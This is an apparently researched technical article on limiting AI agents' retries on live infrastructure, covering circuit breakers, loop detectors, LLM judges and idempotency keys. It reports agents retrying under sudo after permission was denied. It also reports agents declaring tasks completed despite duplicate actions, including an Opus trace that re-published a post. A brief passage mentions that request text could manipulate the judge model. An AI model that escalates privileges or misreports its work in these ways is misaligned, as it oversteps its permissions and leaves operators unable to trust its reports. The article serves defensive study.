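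A threshold of five failures may be too high. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) used a proxy between agents and their tools to inject faults. They flagged 38 runs in which an agent kept retrying a failing tool. These loops averaged 3.9 consecutive retries with the smaller of two models and 4.5 with the larger. A breaker that waited for five failures would have opened at about the time a typical loop ended anyway. Both models were open-weight and well behind today's best, so the exact loop lengths may differ with stronger models.

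*PruneTIR* (2026) describes a similar cut-off inside an agent. If the model repeatedly fails to repair a broken tool call, the system temporarily suspends tool use and makes the model reason without tools. That may be enough to finish a calculation, but an agent can't restart nginx without running a command.

Counting consecutive failures works poorly for agents, which often check on things between attempts. Suppose an agent requests a restart, which fails, then reads the server's status, which succeeds, and does this ten times. Each successful read resets the counter, so the count never passes one despite ten failed restarts. A rate-based breaker would record a 50% failure rate. The simplest fix, as with token buckets, is to count reads and writes separately. An operator could also set the breaker to open after, say, three failures among the last five writes.

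### Which errors should count

A circuit breaker is meant to open when the target service is failing, but many of an agent's errors have other causes. Resilience4j counts every error as a failure by default, so an agent that misspelled a command often enough would open the breaker and lose access to a healthy service.

| Result | Likely cause | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Error 503 or a failed connection | The target is overloaded or down | Failure |
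| Timeout | The target is slow, or the network lost the request or reply | Failure, perhaps with a higher threshold |
| Error 429, "too many requests" | The caller is too fast or has used up a shared quota | Failure, or wait as long as the reply asks |
| Permission denied | The agent's credentials don't allow the action | Ignore |
| Malformed command or missing template | The agent made a mistake | Ignore |
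| `grep` exits with code 1 | The search found no match | Ordinary result |

Resilience4j can count an error as a failure, count it as a success, or ignore it. If an operator lists the errors to count as failures, it counts all others as successes unless the operator also tells it to ignore them. If the breaker is half-open and the control plane's permission check is working, but the system behind it is still down, ten unlisted "permission denied" errors would close the breaker even though no command had reached that system.

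Some errors should count more than others toward opening a breaker. Fowler suggests, as an example, a threshold of 10 for timeouts but 3 for connection failures. *CircuitBreakerConfiguration*, for the breaker in Oracle's cloud client library, lists four error codes (429, 500, 503 and 504), all of which concern overload or faults in the service. Shopify's breaker library, Semian, has a setting that stops out-of-memory errors from opening a breaker on Redis, an in-memory database. A full Redis server refuses new data but can still answer reads, so an open breaker would block calls that work.

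A single reply can also be enough to open the breaker. If an overloaded service replies with a wait time of a few minutes, Microsoft suggests opening the breaker at once and keeping it open for at least that long. This suits agents especially well because they may make calls too slowly to supply the statistics a breaker would otherwise need.

If the breaker ignores permission errors, an agent could hit the same denial twenty times, or try again under `sudo` as some of the Harvard agents did, without tripping it. The harness needs a separate limit for these cases. An agent that reaches the limit should stop and ask someone rather than wait for a timer, because waiting sixty seconds won't give it new permissions.

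A Resilience4j breaker can also open on slow calls, but by default only if every call in the window takes more than a minute. Duration is a poor sign of trouble in agents' work, because a slow command may be installing software or running tests. *TraceLab* (2026) found that between 3% and 5% of coding agents' tool calls took more than a minute, while the median shell command for Claude took less than a second. If the operator sets a tighter limit for agents, it has to differ between kinds of command.

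Some failures never produce an error. Iannillo and colleagues based their fault profile on 57,240 discussion threads from public tool servers. In that profile, 19% of faults were wrong or malformed output returned as a normal result, which a breaker would count as success. Another 10% were delays or calls that never returned, which a breaker can count as failures only if something imposes a timeout.

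### Testing recovery with a real command

A half-open breaker normally uses whatever command arrives next as its test. Resilience4j lets ten calls through and closes the breaker if fewer than half fail. In the stricter version that Microsoft describes, any failure reopens the breaker, and it closes only after a set number of successes in a row.

A failed test does almost no harm if the test is a read. An agent that asks for a list of servers and gets no reply has changed nothing and can ask again later. A write, however, may take effect even when the test appears to fail.

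Suppose an agent wants to add one web server while the control plane is carrying out requests but losing its replies. The breaker opens after three timeouts, but by then three new servers may be running. A minute later, the breaker sends the fourth request as a test. That request also times out, and there may now be four new servers. At the pace in the earlier example, the breaker would send about 50 of these tests in an hour, so it slows the duplication but doesn't stop it.

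Lengthening the wait after each failed test reduces the damage. If the open period starts at one minute and doubles each time, the breaker sends five tests in the first hour. Resilience4j's default of ten test calls is a bad choice for writes because all ten could take effect. An agent working at the median pace would also need almost three minutes to make them.

The breaker can also test for recovery with a harmless request. Microsoft suggests calling a health check that the service provides. An agent's harness could request the server's status and keep writes blocked until it gets an answer. The first write after that may still fail, because status requests and writes often depend on different parts of a system. Before allowing that write, the harness should check whether an earlier attempt already took effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*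 (2026) proposes a wrapper that makes this kind of check before every retry.

*Napkin Problem 11* explains that Semian allows a shorter timeout for test calls than for ordinary ones, on the theory that callers shouldn't wait long for a service that is probably still down. This works for reads, but when the test call is a write, a shorter timeout makes it more likely that the caller gives up on a command that then succeeds.

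Timed tests are also useful only if the fault goes away. In Iannillo and colleagues' fault profile, 91% of faults were permanent. The true share is surely lower, because people are more likely to report a persistent bug than a brief glitch. But when a fault is permanent, each test is another failed command, and a breaker that alerts a person when it opens will do more good than one that keeps testing without alerting anyone.

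### When only part of a system has failed

Brooker argues that circuit breakers work poorly in large systems because such systems rarely fail all at once, and breakers "are designed to turn partial failures into complete failures". His example is a database that divides its records by name among three groups of servers, called shards, for A–H, I–R and S–Z. The A–H shard becomes overloaded when everybody at a convention for people called Aaron tries to sign up. Opening the breaker would also block Jane and Tracy, whose shards still work, but leaving it closed would give no protection against the overload.

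Changing the threshold doesn't fix this. If the three shards receive equal traffic and A–H fails completely, a third of all calls fail. At the .NET default of 10%, the breaker would open and block the two-thirds of calls that work. At the Java default of 50%, it would stay closed. If the sign-ups then raise A–H's share of traffic to 60%, the Java breaker would also open and block the 40% of calls that work.

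The problem may be worse with agents because they keep returning to whatever is broken. If an agent looks after 40 servers and one is unreachable, it will spend much of its time on that one. Three failed commands in a row on that server are weak evidence about the other 39, but a single shared breaker would stop the agent from repairing any of them.

Microsoft recommends narrowing breakers by keeping separate ones for different hosts or API paths. The harness can keep one per machine, since an infrastructure command usually names its target. But Brooker argues that callers mostly don't know, and shouldn't need to know, how a service divides its work internally. The harness can't keep a breaker for each part of the provider's control plane, for example, because the agent can't tell which part will handle its request.

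Narrower breakers also take longer to open because each receives fewer calls. If an agent divides its commands evenly among ten machines, each breaker receives about one every three minutes and would take nearly five hours to reach the Java library's minimum of 100 calls. With a threshold of three failures in a row, an outage of the whole control plane could produce 30 failed commands before all ten breakers opened, compared with three for a shared breaker. An operator can avoid most of this by counting errors from one machine only against that machine's breaker and counting a 503 from the control plane against a shared breaker.

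Another proposal is to block only retries and let every first attempt through, so Jane and Tracy keep their service. Brooker's simulation of this design, described in the previous section, spreads the same total traffic across 10, 100 or 1,000 clients. With more clients, the breakers open too early, while token buckets allow too many retries. Brooker notes that clients could share what they know, but that would make the system considerably more complex.

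A breaker that blocks only retries gives less protection than one that blocks all calls, because new commands still reach a service that may be completely down. Like a token bucket, it also has to run somewhere that can recognise when the model repeats a command, such as the harness.

Even a well-placed breaker can delay recovery. Ghadge (2024), in *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems*, points out that a struggling service may still handle some requests, and a breaker wastes that capacity by stopping all of them. He also dislikes having two modes of behaviour, because engineers then have to test one that appears only during failures. The breaker in his example opens at a 10% failure rate, so it could cut off a service that was still answering 90% of requests. Google's retry ratio would not block any first attempts.

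### Measured effects of breaker settings

The most thorough experiments are now several years old and concern a simpler mechanism. *An Empirical Study of Service Mesh Traffic Management Policies for Microservices* (Saleh Sedghpour, Klein and Tordsson, 2022) tested Istio, a layer of proxies that manages traffic between the parts of an application. In these tests, Istio's circuit breaker was a limit on the number of waiting requests. It returns error 503 when the queue is full and accepts requests again as soon as there is room, so it has no open period and no half-open test.

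The experiments used a demonstration shop made of 11 small services. One visit to the shopping cart sets off six internal requests along a chain of three services. The 320 reported experiments lasted five minutes each and included 110 million requests in total. Capacity here means the highest rate at which requests succeeded within 100 milliseconds.

The experiment compared queue limits of 1, 20 and 1,024 at 120% of capacity. A limit of 1 kept responses fast but turned away many requests that the shop could have served. A limit of 1,024 accepted more but made everyone wait, and 20 gave the best balance. A limit at the entrance to the shop rejected excess requests before any other service had worked on them, whereas with a limit further along the chain, the visitor got the same error later, after the earlier services had done unnecessary work.

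Raising the maximum number of retries from one to ten slightly increased the number of successes but also lengthened response times, and combining retries with a very short queue risked a retry storm. Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues concluded that circuit breakers and retries help with brief overloads but are not a good choice for lasting ones. The limit of 20 comes from one application on one set of machines. A queue limit would rarely affect a single agent that waits for each command to finish.

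In *Resilient Microservices*, Mohammad (2025) reviewed 26 studies and reported that overly tight breaker thresholds reduce throughput. Mohammad also ran a one-minute simulation with 200 requests a second, in which the service's response time rose from 300 to 1,500 milliseconds.

| Strategy | Requests that failed | Slowest 1% took at least |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential backoff without jitter | 17% | 2,600 ms |
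| Exponential backoff with jitter | 6% | 1,400 ms |
| Limited retries and a circuit breaker | 3% | 1,100 ms |

The last row reflects two changes, so the breaker may account for only part of the improvement. Mohammad doesn't give the breaker's settings, which makes the result hard to use for choosing a threshold.

The agent proxy built by Agyemang and colleagues is the closest of these to an agent's own work. In April 2026 they started 11 Claude Code agents on one API key, and three failed because of dropped connections or server errors. They then simulated groups of agents calling an artificial model server. In groups of ten or more, 72% to 100% of agents failed without the proxy, compared with 0% to 18% with it.

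The breaker was only one of several mechanisms in the proxy. Switching mechanisms off selectively showed that retrying inside the proxy mattered most. With only a limit on simultaneous requests, 82% of agents still failed. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, whereas a harness like Joshi's Crewroom retries for minutes, so the proxy would help less with a real harness. All the calls went to a model server, where a half-open test uses a few tokens at most, so the experiment doesn't show how often a breaker should allow a test that might add a server or restart a database.

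## Recognising a repeated action when the agent changes the command

A retry budget or circuit breaker can count repeated attempts at an action only if it can recognise them. Ordinary retry code makes this easy because it sends the same request again. An agent whose restart command fails may instead add `sudo`, use another tool or write a script with the same aim. A counter that compares exact requests treats each attempt as new and starts again from zero.

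Every counter of repeated actions has a key, which is the part of a command that must match for two commands to count as the same. The counter will miss repeats in which the agent changed a detail if the key includes too much of the command, and will treat unrelated commands as repeats if the key includes too little.

### Five ways to restart nginx

Suppose a typing mistake in nginx's configuration file prevents nginx from starting on a machine called web-1. No restart can work until somebody corrects the file. The agent has a shell on web-1 and access to AWS's tool server, and it makes five attempts:

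1. In the shell, `systemctl restart nginx`
2. In the shell, `sudo systemctl restart nginx`
3. In the shell, `service nginx restart`
4. Through `call_aws`, a `SendCommand` request that runs `systemctl restart nginx` on web-1
5. Through `run_script`, a Python program that uses `SendCommand` to stop nginx on web-1, waits ten seconds and starts it again

| Key | Count after five attempts | Other work that raises the count |
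|---|---|---|
| Command text | 1 for each of five texts | None |
| Tool | 3 for the shell, 1 for `call_aws`, 1 for `run_script` | Every other shell command |
| Target (nginx on web-1) | 5 | Reading nginx's log, correcting its configuration |
| Goal (restart nginx on web-1) | 5 | None, if the harness identifies the goal correctly |

With a limit of three, the command-text counter never stops the agent. The other three counters reach the limit at the third attempt, but the tool counter would also reach it if the agent read three files.

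The target counter reaches five only if the harness can find the target in every attempt. In the fifth attempt the target is inside a Python program, so a harness that doesn't read the program would count four. An operator can avoid most false matches by counting only commands that try to change something and fail. Reading the log changes nothing, and correcting the configuration file normally succeeds. The harness would also have to look up the final status of the fourth attempt, because `SendCommand` returns "Pending" before the restart has run.

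The agent's goal is the best key for matching repeated actions, but it is the hardest to compute because it doesn't appear in the command. The goal also has to be narrow, since "get the website working" would cover both the five restarts and the correction that finally fixes the problem.

A hand-written list of equivalent commands is an easy but approximate way to recognise a repeated action. In lean_ctx, *loop_detection.rs* groups `grep`, `rg`, `find` and several other search commands with lean_ctx's own search tools. An operator could group the common ways to restart a service in the same way, though the list would miss any method that nobody thought of.

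Developers can also let each tool define its own key for recognising repeated calls. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* describes a setting called `loopKey` in one of the company's libraries. By default, any change to a tool's inputs resets the count of repeated calls, so a new timestamp in each call prevents detection. With `loopKey`, the developer chooses which inputs to compare. A restart tool that takes the machine and the service as separate inputs could use those two as its key. This is harder with a shell tool, which receives everything as one string.

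OpenRouter counts five identical calls in a single turn as one, because the model has not received a result between them. That makes sense for detecting a stuck model, but five simultaneous requests to add a web server still add five servers.

### Step limits

A step limit needs no key because it caps the total number of actions in a run. Yang and colleagues used a limit of 100 steps when they tested four agents on Microsoft Azure. Each agent managed virtual machines through a different interface. The researchers ran each machine-creation task eight times with different prompts and averaged the step counts.

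| Interface | Creating machines | Updating machines | Monitoring machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python library | 67% success, 4.5 steps | 67%, 2.0 | 80%, 1.25 |
| Command line | 100%, 1.6 | 67%, 3.0 | 80%, 1.0 |
| Terraform (infrastructure-as-code) | 100%, 2.0 | 33%, 5.0 | 40%, 2.5 |
| Web console | 33%, 46.0 | 67%, 20.0 | 100%, 2.75 |

When the web-console agent had to create three machines on a shared network, it kept failing until it reached the step limit. Yang and colleagues attribute this agent's failures to wrong clicks and not finding the right sequence of clicks. The other agents could sometimes use return codes and error logs to correct a mistake, but the console's error messages were harder to interpret.

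The agents used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so their success rates are weak evidence about current models, but the spread in step counts is more useful. A limit of 20 steps would be ample for the command-line agent, but it would stop a typical successful web-console run less than halfway through when the task was to create machines. Twenty is the default in a wrapper that Hazy Research, a Stanford group, provides for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, has no limit on turns by default.

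Step limits also act late. At the median pace on the Harvard cluster, an agent takes 28 minutes to use 100 steps, and all 100 could be failed restarts. A script with its own loop uses only one step, however many commands it sends. Legitimate work can also take many steps; as Bolin noted, one request to Codex can lead to hundreds of tool calls. tianpan.co's *Agent Circuit Breakers* points out that raising the limit for one difficult task also raises the damage the next runaway agent can do.

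### Identical calls and identical results

A more selective detector compares the tool name and arguments of recent calls, often by hashing them into short fingerprints that are the same whenever the inputs are the same. The rules below come from OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*; *Stuck Loop Detection* from pydantic-deep, a Python agent library; *Tool-loop detection* from OpenClaw, an open-source agent; and *fix(core): hard-stop repeated identical tool calls* (he-yufeng, 2026), a change to the coding agent Qwen Code. The last column assumes one call every 17 seconds, the median interval on the Harvard cluster.

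| Harness | What has to repeat | Trigger | On by default | Time from first call to trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Same action, same result | 4 times | Yes | 51 s |
| OpenHands | Same action, each time with an error | 3 times | Yes | 34 s |
| pydantic-deep | Same call in a row | 3 times | Yes | 34 s |
| Qwen Code | Same call in a row | 5 times | Yes | 68 s |
| OpenClaw | Same call, same result | Warning at 10, block at 20 | No | 5 min 23 s to block |

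None of these rules would catch the five restarts, since no two commands are identical. *Agent Circuit Breakers* recommends normalising the arguments first, for example by trimming spaces and putting fields in a fixed order. This removes formatting differences, but a restart that uses `service` would still not match one that uses `systemctl`.

To detect repeated actions, OpenHands compares the tool name, the content of the action and the "thought", which is the reasoning the model writes alongside the action. A model that repeats a restart command word for word but explains it differently each time would therefore escape detection. For commands on live systems, leaving the thought out of the comparison would be safer.

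The harnesses also differ on what resets the count. In Qwen Code, a single different call resets it, so an agent that reads a log between restarts never reaches five. OpenRouter keeps a separate count for each tool, and calls to other tools don't reset it. This works better for an agent that checks on a service between attempts.

Unlike a circuit breaker, this kind of detector can catch a loop where every call succeeds, as tool-loop-guard's *Crate tool_loop_guard* points out. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro - Tool Call Looping Bug*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that a model kept repeating a successful tool call, in some cases for 37 hours.

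A reviewer of the Qwen Code change tested an early version of the guard, with a limit of ten, against a fake model that requested the same shell command in every reply. Qwen Code ran the command nine times with the guard; without it, the command ran 60 times before the test's own cap ended the loop. When the fake model instead sent 12 identical shell commands and one file read in every reply, the guard blocked all the shell commands, but the file reads kept the loop going. The final version lowers the limit to five and stays on even when the user switches off other loop detection.

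The same rules also stop agents that are waiting for something. Suppose an agent checks every 17 seconds on a rollout, in which Kubernetes gradually replaces old copies of a program with new ones. Qwen Code would stop the agent at the fifth check even if every check showed progress, because its rule ignores results. he-yufeng acknowledges that a legitimate workflow now triggers the guard if it makes the same call five times in a row. OpenHands compares results, so it would not stop the agent while the checks showed progress, but it might if they showed no change for a minute.

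OpenClaw handles waiting more carefully, with a separate detector for polling. When it compares the results of shell commands, it ignores details such as duration and process ID, which would make otherwise identical results look different. Another OpenClaw change, *feat: add stuck loop detection and exponential backoff infrastructure for agent polling*, lengthens the wait between checks from 5 to 60 seconds while a command produces no output. An operator can also give the agent a single command that waits, such as `kubectl rollout status`, which keeps running until the rollout finishes, so the harness counts only one call.

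Harness builders disagree about whether capable models need loop detection. OpenClaw leaves its main detector off and recommends it for smaller models, on the grounds that flagship models rarely need it. According to a comment in koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, part of another harness, Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection. That may be reasonable for coding, where a wasted call does little harm, but on a live server even a few extra restarts interrupt users.

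### Alternating commands and unchanged state

An agent can also alternate between two actions, such as repeatedly changing nginx's port from 80 to 8080 and back. Each edit differs from the one before, so a counter of consecutive identical calls never passes one. OpenHands flags an agent that alternates between two action-result pairs after six cycles, and OpenClaw has a similar detector. If the agent also restarts nginx after each edit, the pattern has four steps instead of two and no longer matches the OpenHands rule.

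Waiting can trigger this detector too. An agent that alternates between `sleep 30` and a status check reaches six cycles in a little over three minutes if the status doesn't change.

The harness can also ignore the commands and check whether anything has changed. The zeptoclaw assistant, for example, hashes the contents of the screen and treats three unchanged screens in a row as a sign that the agent is stuck. On a server, the harness could record whether nginx is running before and after each command. Nginx is still down after all five restarts, so the harness can count five failures without interpreting the commands. This is probably the most reliable way to catch a disguised retry of a known operation.

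Checking whether the system's state has changed can reveal a repeated action even when the command is different, but only if the harness knows which state to watch. An agent that keeps adding web servers changes the state every time, so harmful repetition counts as progress. Careful diagnosis can trigger a false alarm, because an agent can spend ten minutes reading logs before it changes anything. Counting only attempted changes avoids that false alarm, but doesn't help with the extra servers.

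### A second model as judge

Gemini CLI also uses a second model to check whether the agent's recent steps form a loop. Unlike a hash comparison, this check can detect that five different commands are all attempts to restart nginx.

An LLM judge can also mistake useful work for a loop. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, explains that the judge was stopping legitimate batch jobs, such as adding a header to many files. Edits to different files looked like repetition because the judge couldn't see the user's original request and wasn't told to compare arguments. Restarting nginx once on each of 40 machines could look like a loop for the same reasons.

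The fix, merged in March 2026, gives the judge the original request and tells it to compare details such as file paths and content. It also moves the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and increases the default interval between checks from 3 turns to 10. An automated reviewer warned that text in a user's request could now manipulate the judge, and the final version puts the request inside tags that mark it as the user's. The new tests confirm that the request reaches the judge but don't measure how often the judge is right.

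At the Harvard pace, forty turns take about 11 minutes, which is enough time for dozens of restarts on a live system. An operator could instead call the judge after the third failed change, when there is already some reason for suspicion and only a short history to read.

Any of these detectors can be wrong, so the first detection does not have to end the run. According to koda_core, Gemini CLI first sends the model a message telling it to step back, and stops the run only at the second detection.

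### Retries of tools that don't exist

A request for a tool that isn't on the harness's list will fail every time, so recognising this kind of repeated error takes no judgement. Pan's *Retry Budgets for LLM Agents* cites "a recent benchmark" in which 90.8% of agents' retries went to tools that didn't exist.

The 90% figure in Towards Data Science's *Your ReAct Agent Is Wasting 90% of Its Retries* comes from a simulation with no language model. Emmimal's code page, *ReAct Retry Waste Analysis*, sets the rate of invented tool names at 28% and gives each one exactly three retries. The simulation produced 155 invented names, which account for 465 of the 466 wasted retries, out of 513 retries in total. With one retry per invented name and everything else unchanged, the figure would have been about 77%. The figure follows from the settings, so it doesn't show how often real agents waste retries.

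The underlying advice is still sound. A harness can check a tool's name against its own list, refuse the call without using up a retry and send the model the valid names. When its main detector is on, OpenClaw blocks repeated calls to the same missing tool after ten misses by default, which seems like a high limit.

### Separate budgets for retrying, replanning and switching tools

Even a harness that recognises the five restarts as one effort needs a limit on how much variation to allow. Trying a second tool is often the right response to a failure, so a limit on retries alone may be too strict or may miss the switch entirely. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) proposes a system with separate budgets for retries, new plans, tool substitutions, switches to another model, time and cost. Every recovery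 attempt, even a failed one, uses up some of the budget.

Suppose an operator allows two retries, one substitution and one new plan. If each new plan allowed another substitution and each tool allowed another two retries, the agent could make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 attempts. Because the budgets cover the whole task and are never refilled, the maximum is 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5. In the nginx example, the `sudo` and `service` versions would use the two retries, the `call_aws` version would use the substitution, and the script would use the new plan. The agent would then have to stop or ask for help.

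The system also matches its response to the type of failure. For example, it waits and retries after a timeout, but repairs malformed arguments. Suresh Babu and Agrawal tested this on 100 artificial tasks with simulated tools and seven types of injected fault. Across 9,000 runs of five methods, their system completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for retrying alone and 93.8% for replanning after every failure. They then gave all three methods the same number of recovery attempts.

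| Recovery attempts allowed | Matched response | New plan each time | Retry only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 88.2% | 85.3% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The advantage is largest when only one attempt is allowed and nearly disappears at five. In a separate test, removing the component that classifies failures lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7%. In runs with at least one fault, the system completed every task with outdated or contradictory information, but only 79% of those with timeouts and 75% of those with unavailable tools, the two faults most relevant to infrastructure. Retrying alone did worse on both, at 63% and 64%.

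Suresh Babu and Agrawal wrote the tasks, the faults and the recovery rules, and they acknowledge that these may fit together too well. When they added a live model, all three methods completed all 15 tasks both times, so that test didn't show which was best. The results support choosing the right response to a failure, but they don't show whether splitting the budget helps, because no experiment compared separate budgets with a single shared one. The simulated tools mostly looked things up or did calculations, so an unnecessary retry couldn't restart a server or create a duplicate.

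In this system, the program around the model selects each recovery action, so it can count the action against the right budget. This is harder in a harness like Codex, where the model selects the next command and the harness has to work out whether it is a retry, a substitution or a new plan. The harness could require the model to label each attempt, but a retry labelled as new work would not count against the retry budget.

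## When the agent cannot tell whether a command ran

Retry budgets and circuit breakers limit how often an agent tries a command, but even one extra attempt can do harm if the first one worked. If the network loses the reply to "add one web server", an agent with a budget of one retry can create a second server, and the circuit breaker records only a timeout followed by a success.

### One deployment, several hidden outcomes

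An agent has to deploy version 2.4 of a shop's checkout service to production. At 12:00:00 it sends a request to start the deployment, and at 12:00:30 the harness reports a timeout. Each such request starts a new deployment, which replaces the running copies of the service and may also change its database. At 12:00:35 the agent checks the list of deployments.

| Hidden outcome | What happened | List at 12:00:35 | If the agent sends the request again |
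|---|---|---|---|
| Lost request | The request never arrived | Empty | One deployment |
| Lost reply | The deployment started at 12:00:01, but the reply never arrived | Shows the deployment | Two deployments |
| Late execution | The request waits in a queue and runs at 12:01:30 | Empty | Two deployments |
| Stale read | The deployment started at 12:00:01, but the list is two minutes out of date | Empty | Two deployments |

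The list can confirm that the command ran only if the deployment is on it. An empty list is consistent with three of the four outcomes, and retrying is right in only one of those three.

Some message systems resend a request until the receiver confirms it, so if a confirmation is lost, the same request can arrive twice. This double delivery produces no error. The agent sends one request and gets one success message, but two deployments start. A limit on the agent's retries can't prevent this because the agent never retried.

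Stale reads are normal in control planes. AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API* warns that a query right after a server launch may return "InvalidInstanceID.NotFound" even though the server exists. The same error after a request to terminate a server doesn't mean the server has stopped. AWS advises customers to repeat the query, waiting a couple of seconds at first and gradually increasing the wait to a few minutes.

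### How often agents run a command twice

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) used a benchmark called Limbo to measure how agents handle these situations. It simulates six services (social media posts, billing, tickets, email, a database and deployments) and includes twelve kinds of task, such as rolling out a release to staging and then to production. In most episodes, Li's software injects a fault at one chosen command. The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models from five companies.

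There are twelve types of fault. In eight of them, the agent's view can differ from what happened or leave it uncertain:

- The agent gets a timeout or an error 500, and the command either ran or didn't (four types).
- The command runs late, either 90 seconds after the request or after a random delay between 40 seconds and two hours (two types).
- A batch of changes stops halfway, and the agent gets a timeout.
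- The service receives the request twice, and the agent gets a success message.

The other four are plain failures, such as a rate limit or an outage, in which the command never runs.

Limbo records every effect in a ledger the agent can't read, and a program grades each episode from the ledger and the final state of the services. An episode is an "exactly-once success" if the agent finishes the task and no required effect happens too many times. Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it, since the customer was still charged twice. The agent can also wait, or ask a simulated human operator who knows what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes.

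This table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate. Li's frontier group is GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The weaker models are GPT-5.4 mini and MAI Code 1.1 Flash.

| Fault | What the agent sees | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Command ran but returned an error | Error 500 | 8% | 47% |
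| Late execution (90 seconds) | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| Double delivery | Success | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models have nearly solved the problem of lost replies. After a timeout, they usually check whether the command ran, and they don't repeat it if it did. When the command had not run, agents completed the task 99% of the time, so they weren't avoiding duplicates simply by never retrying.

Checking for a command's effect before retrying fails when the command runs late. In one trace, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find its own, published again and reported the task as completed. The first post then appeared 90 seconds after the original request.

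Models differed more on late execution than on double delivery. Duplicate rates on late execution ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In another trace of the LinkedIn task, Astra asked the human operator instead of posting again. On double delivery, nearly every model had a duplicate rate of 74% or 75%, because there is no error for a better model to respond to.

Agents that waited before retrying did no better. All 123 that waited at least a minute after a late-execution timeout and then repeated the command produced a duplicate. Nearly all were using services whose listings lag by two or three minutes, and waited for that lag to pass, counting from the timeout. But if the command runs 90 seconds after the request and takes two more minutes to appear in the listing, a check two and a half minutes after the request still finds nothing.

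Frontier models duplicated 31% of non-idempotent commands when the listing they could check lagged, and 28% when it was up to date. When they had no way to check whether a command had run, they usually asked the operator, and duplicated only 13%.

These rates apply only after a fault has occurred. Li simulated the services and chose how often each fault occurs, so the rates don't show how often a real control plane runs a command late or twice. They may also make the agents look more reliable than they are, because every task ended with an instruction to do each action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates under late execution rose from 58% to 71% across six models.

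### Silent retries and false reports

Retries hidden from the model do more damage. Li added a layer that behaved like a common client library, repeating timeouts and server errors up to three times without reporting the retries to the model. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50% because the layer had already repeated the command before the model could check. Operators should therefore turn off automatic retries for any command that changes something and has no idempotency key.

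The harness made little difference. GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI had duplicate rates of 27% to 30%, compared with 26% for a minimal loop that Li wrote.

Idempotency keys had a much larger effect. In the standard version of Limbo, only billing and one social platform accept them. Li then made every non-idempotent command accept a key and described the new field in the tool's documentation. Agents supplied keys in 98% of episodes with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

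The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. Among late-execution retries, agents reused the original key 432 times, with no duplicates. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two more cases the agent changed the key for the retry, for example by appending "-retry1", and both produced duplicates.

In *UndoBench* (2026), plain retries after a lost reply duplicated 512 of 960 effects. Attaching an idempotency key to every command that changed something eliminated duplicates on the three test endpoints whose servers tracked keys, but couldn't help where the server ignored them.

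An operator can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes with duplicates, and in 80% they also listed no operation as uncertain. Ordinary tests can miss duplicates too. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes two runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send eight coworkers $200 each, and the first payment returned an error after it had gone through. In one run the agent checked and moved on, and in the other it paid the first coworker twice. Both runs passed the task's test, which checked who received money but not how many times.

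### Why checking first cannot be enough

Li proves that checking before a retry can't rule out duplicates unless there is a known limit on how late a command may run. In the deployment example, suppose the request has no key and times out at time *t*₀. The request never runs in world A, but runs at *t*₀ + δ in world B. New deployments take time λ to appear on the list.

1. In world A, the agent can finish the task only by sending the request again. If it always finishes within a time *T*, it must do so by *t*₀ + *T*.
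2. Until *t*₀ + δ + λ, the list looks the same in both worlds.
3. If δ is greater than *T* + λ, the agent in world B has exactly the same information when it decides, so it also sends the request again.
4. The original request then runs as well, and world B ends up with two deployments.

For example, if the list is always up to date and an agent always finishes within ten minutes, it will deploy twice whenever a request without a key runs eleven minutes late. A better model would also deploy twice, because the agent has no information that distinguishes a late request from a lost one.

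An operator can get around the result by dropping any one of the proof's assumptions. An agent that stops and reports the deployment as uncertain never duplicates it, but in world A nothing gets deployed. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* calls it relatively simple to perform an action at most once or at least once, but it is hard to guarantee both together.

If the service guarantees that no request runs more than Δ after the timeout, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check whether the command ran. Li tested this with a layer that held back each repeated command until the wait was over. The times are averages per episode, in simulated minutes.

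| Method | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Time | Exactly once, delay of 40 s to 2 h | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 min | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 min | Not tested | |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys, attached automatically | 93% | 1.5 min | 94% | 1.5 min |

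Waiting two minutes works better than keys when the delay is short and known, and it adds less than a minute per episode. When delays are long and unpredictable, 16% of episodes still have a duplicate even with an hour's wait. Li invented the distribution of delays, so a different one would change the 16%, but any fixed wait fails if commands can run after it ends.

Few services document a limit on how late a request may run. AWS's advice to keep checking for a few minutes covers only how long a finished change takes to appear.

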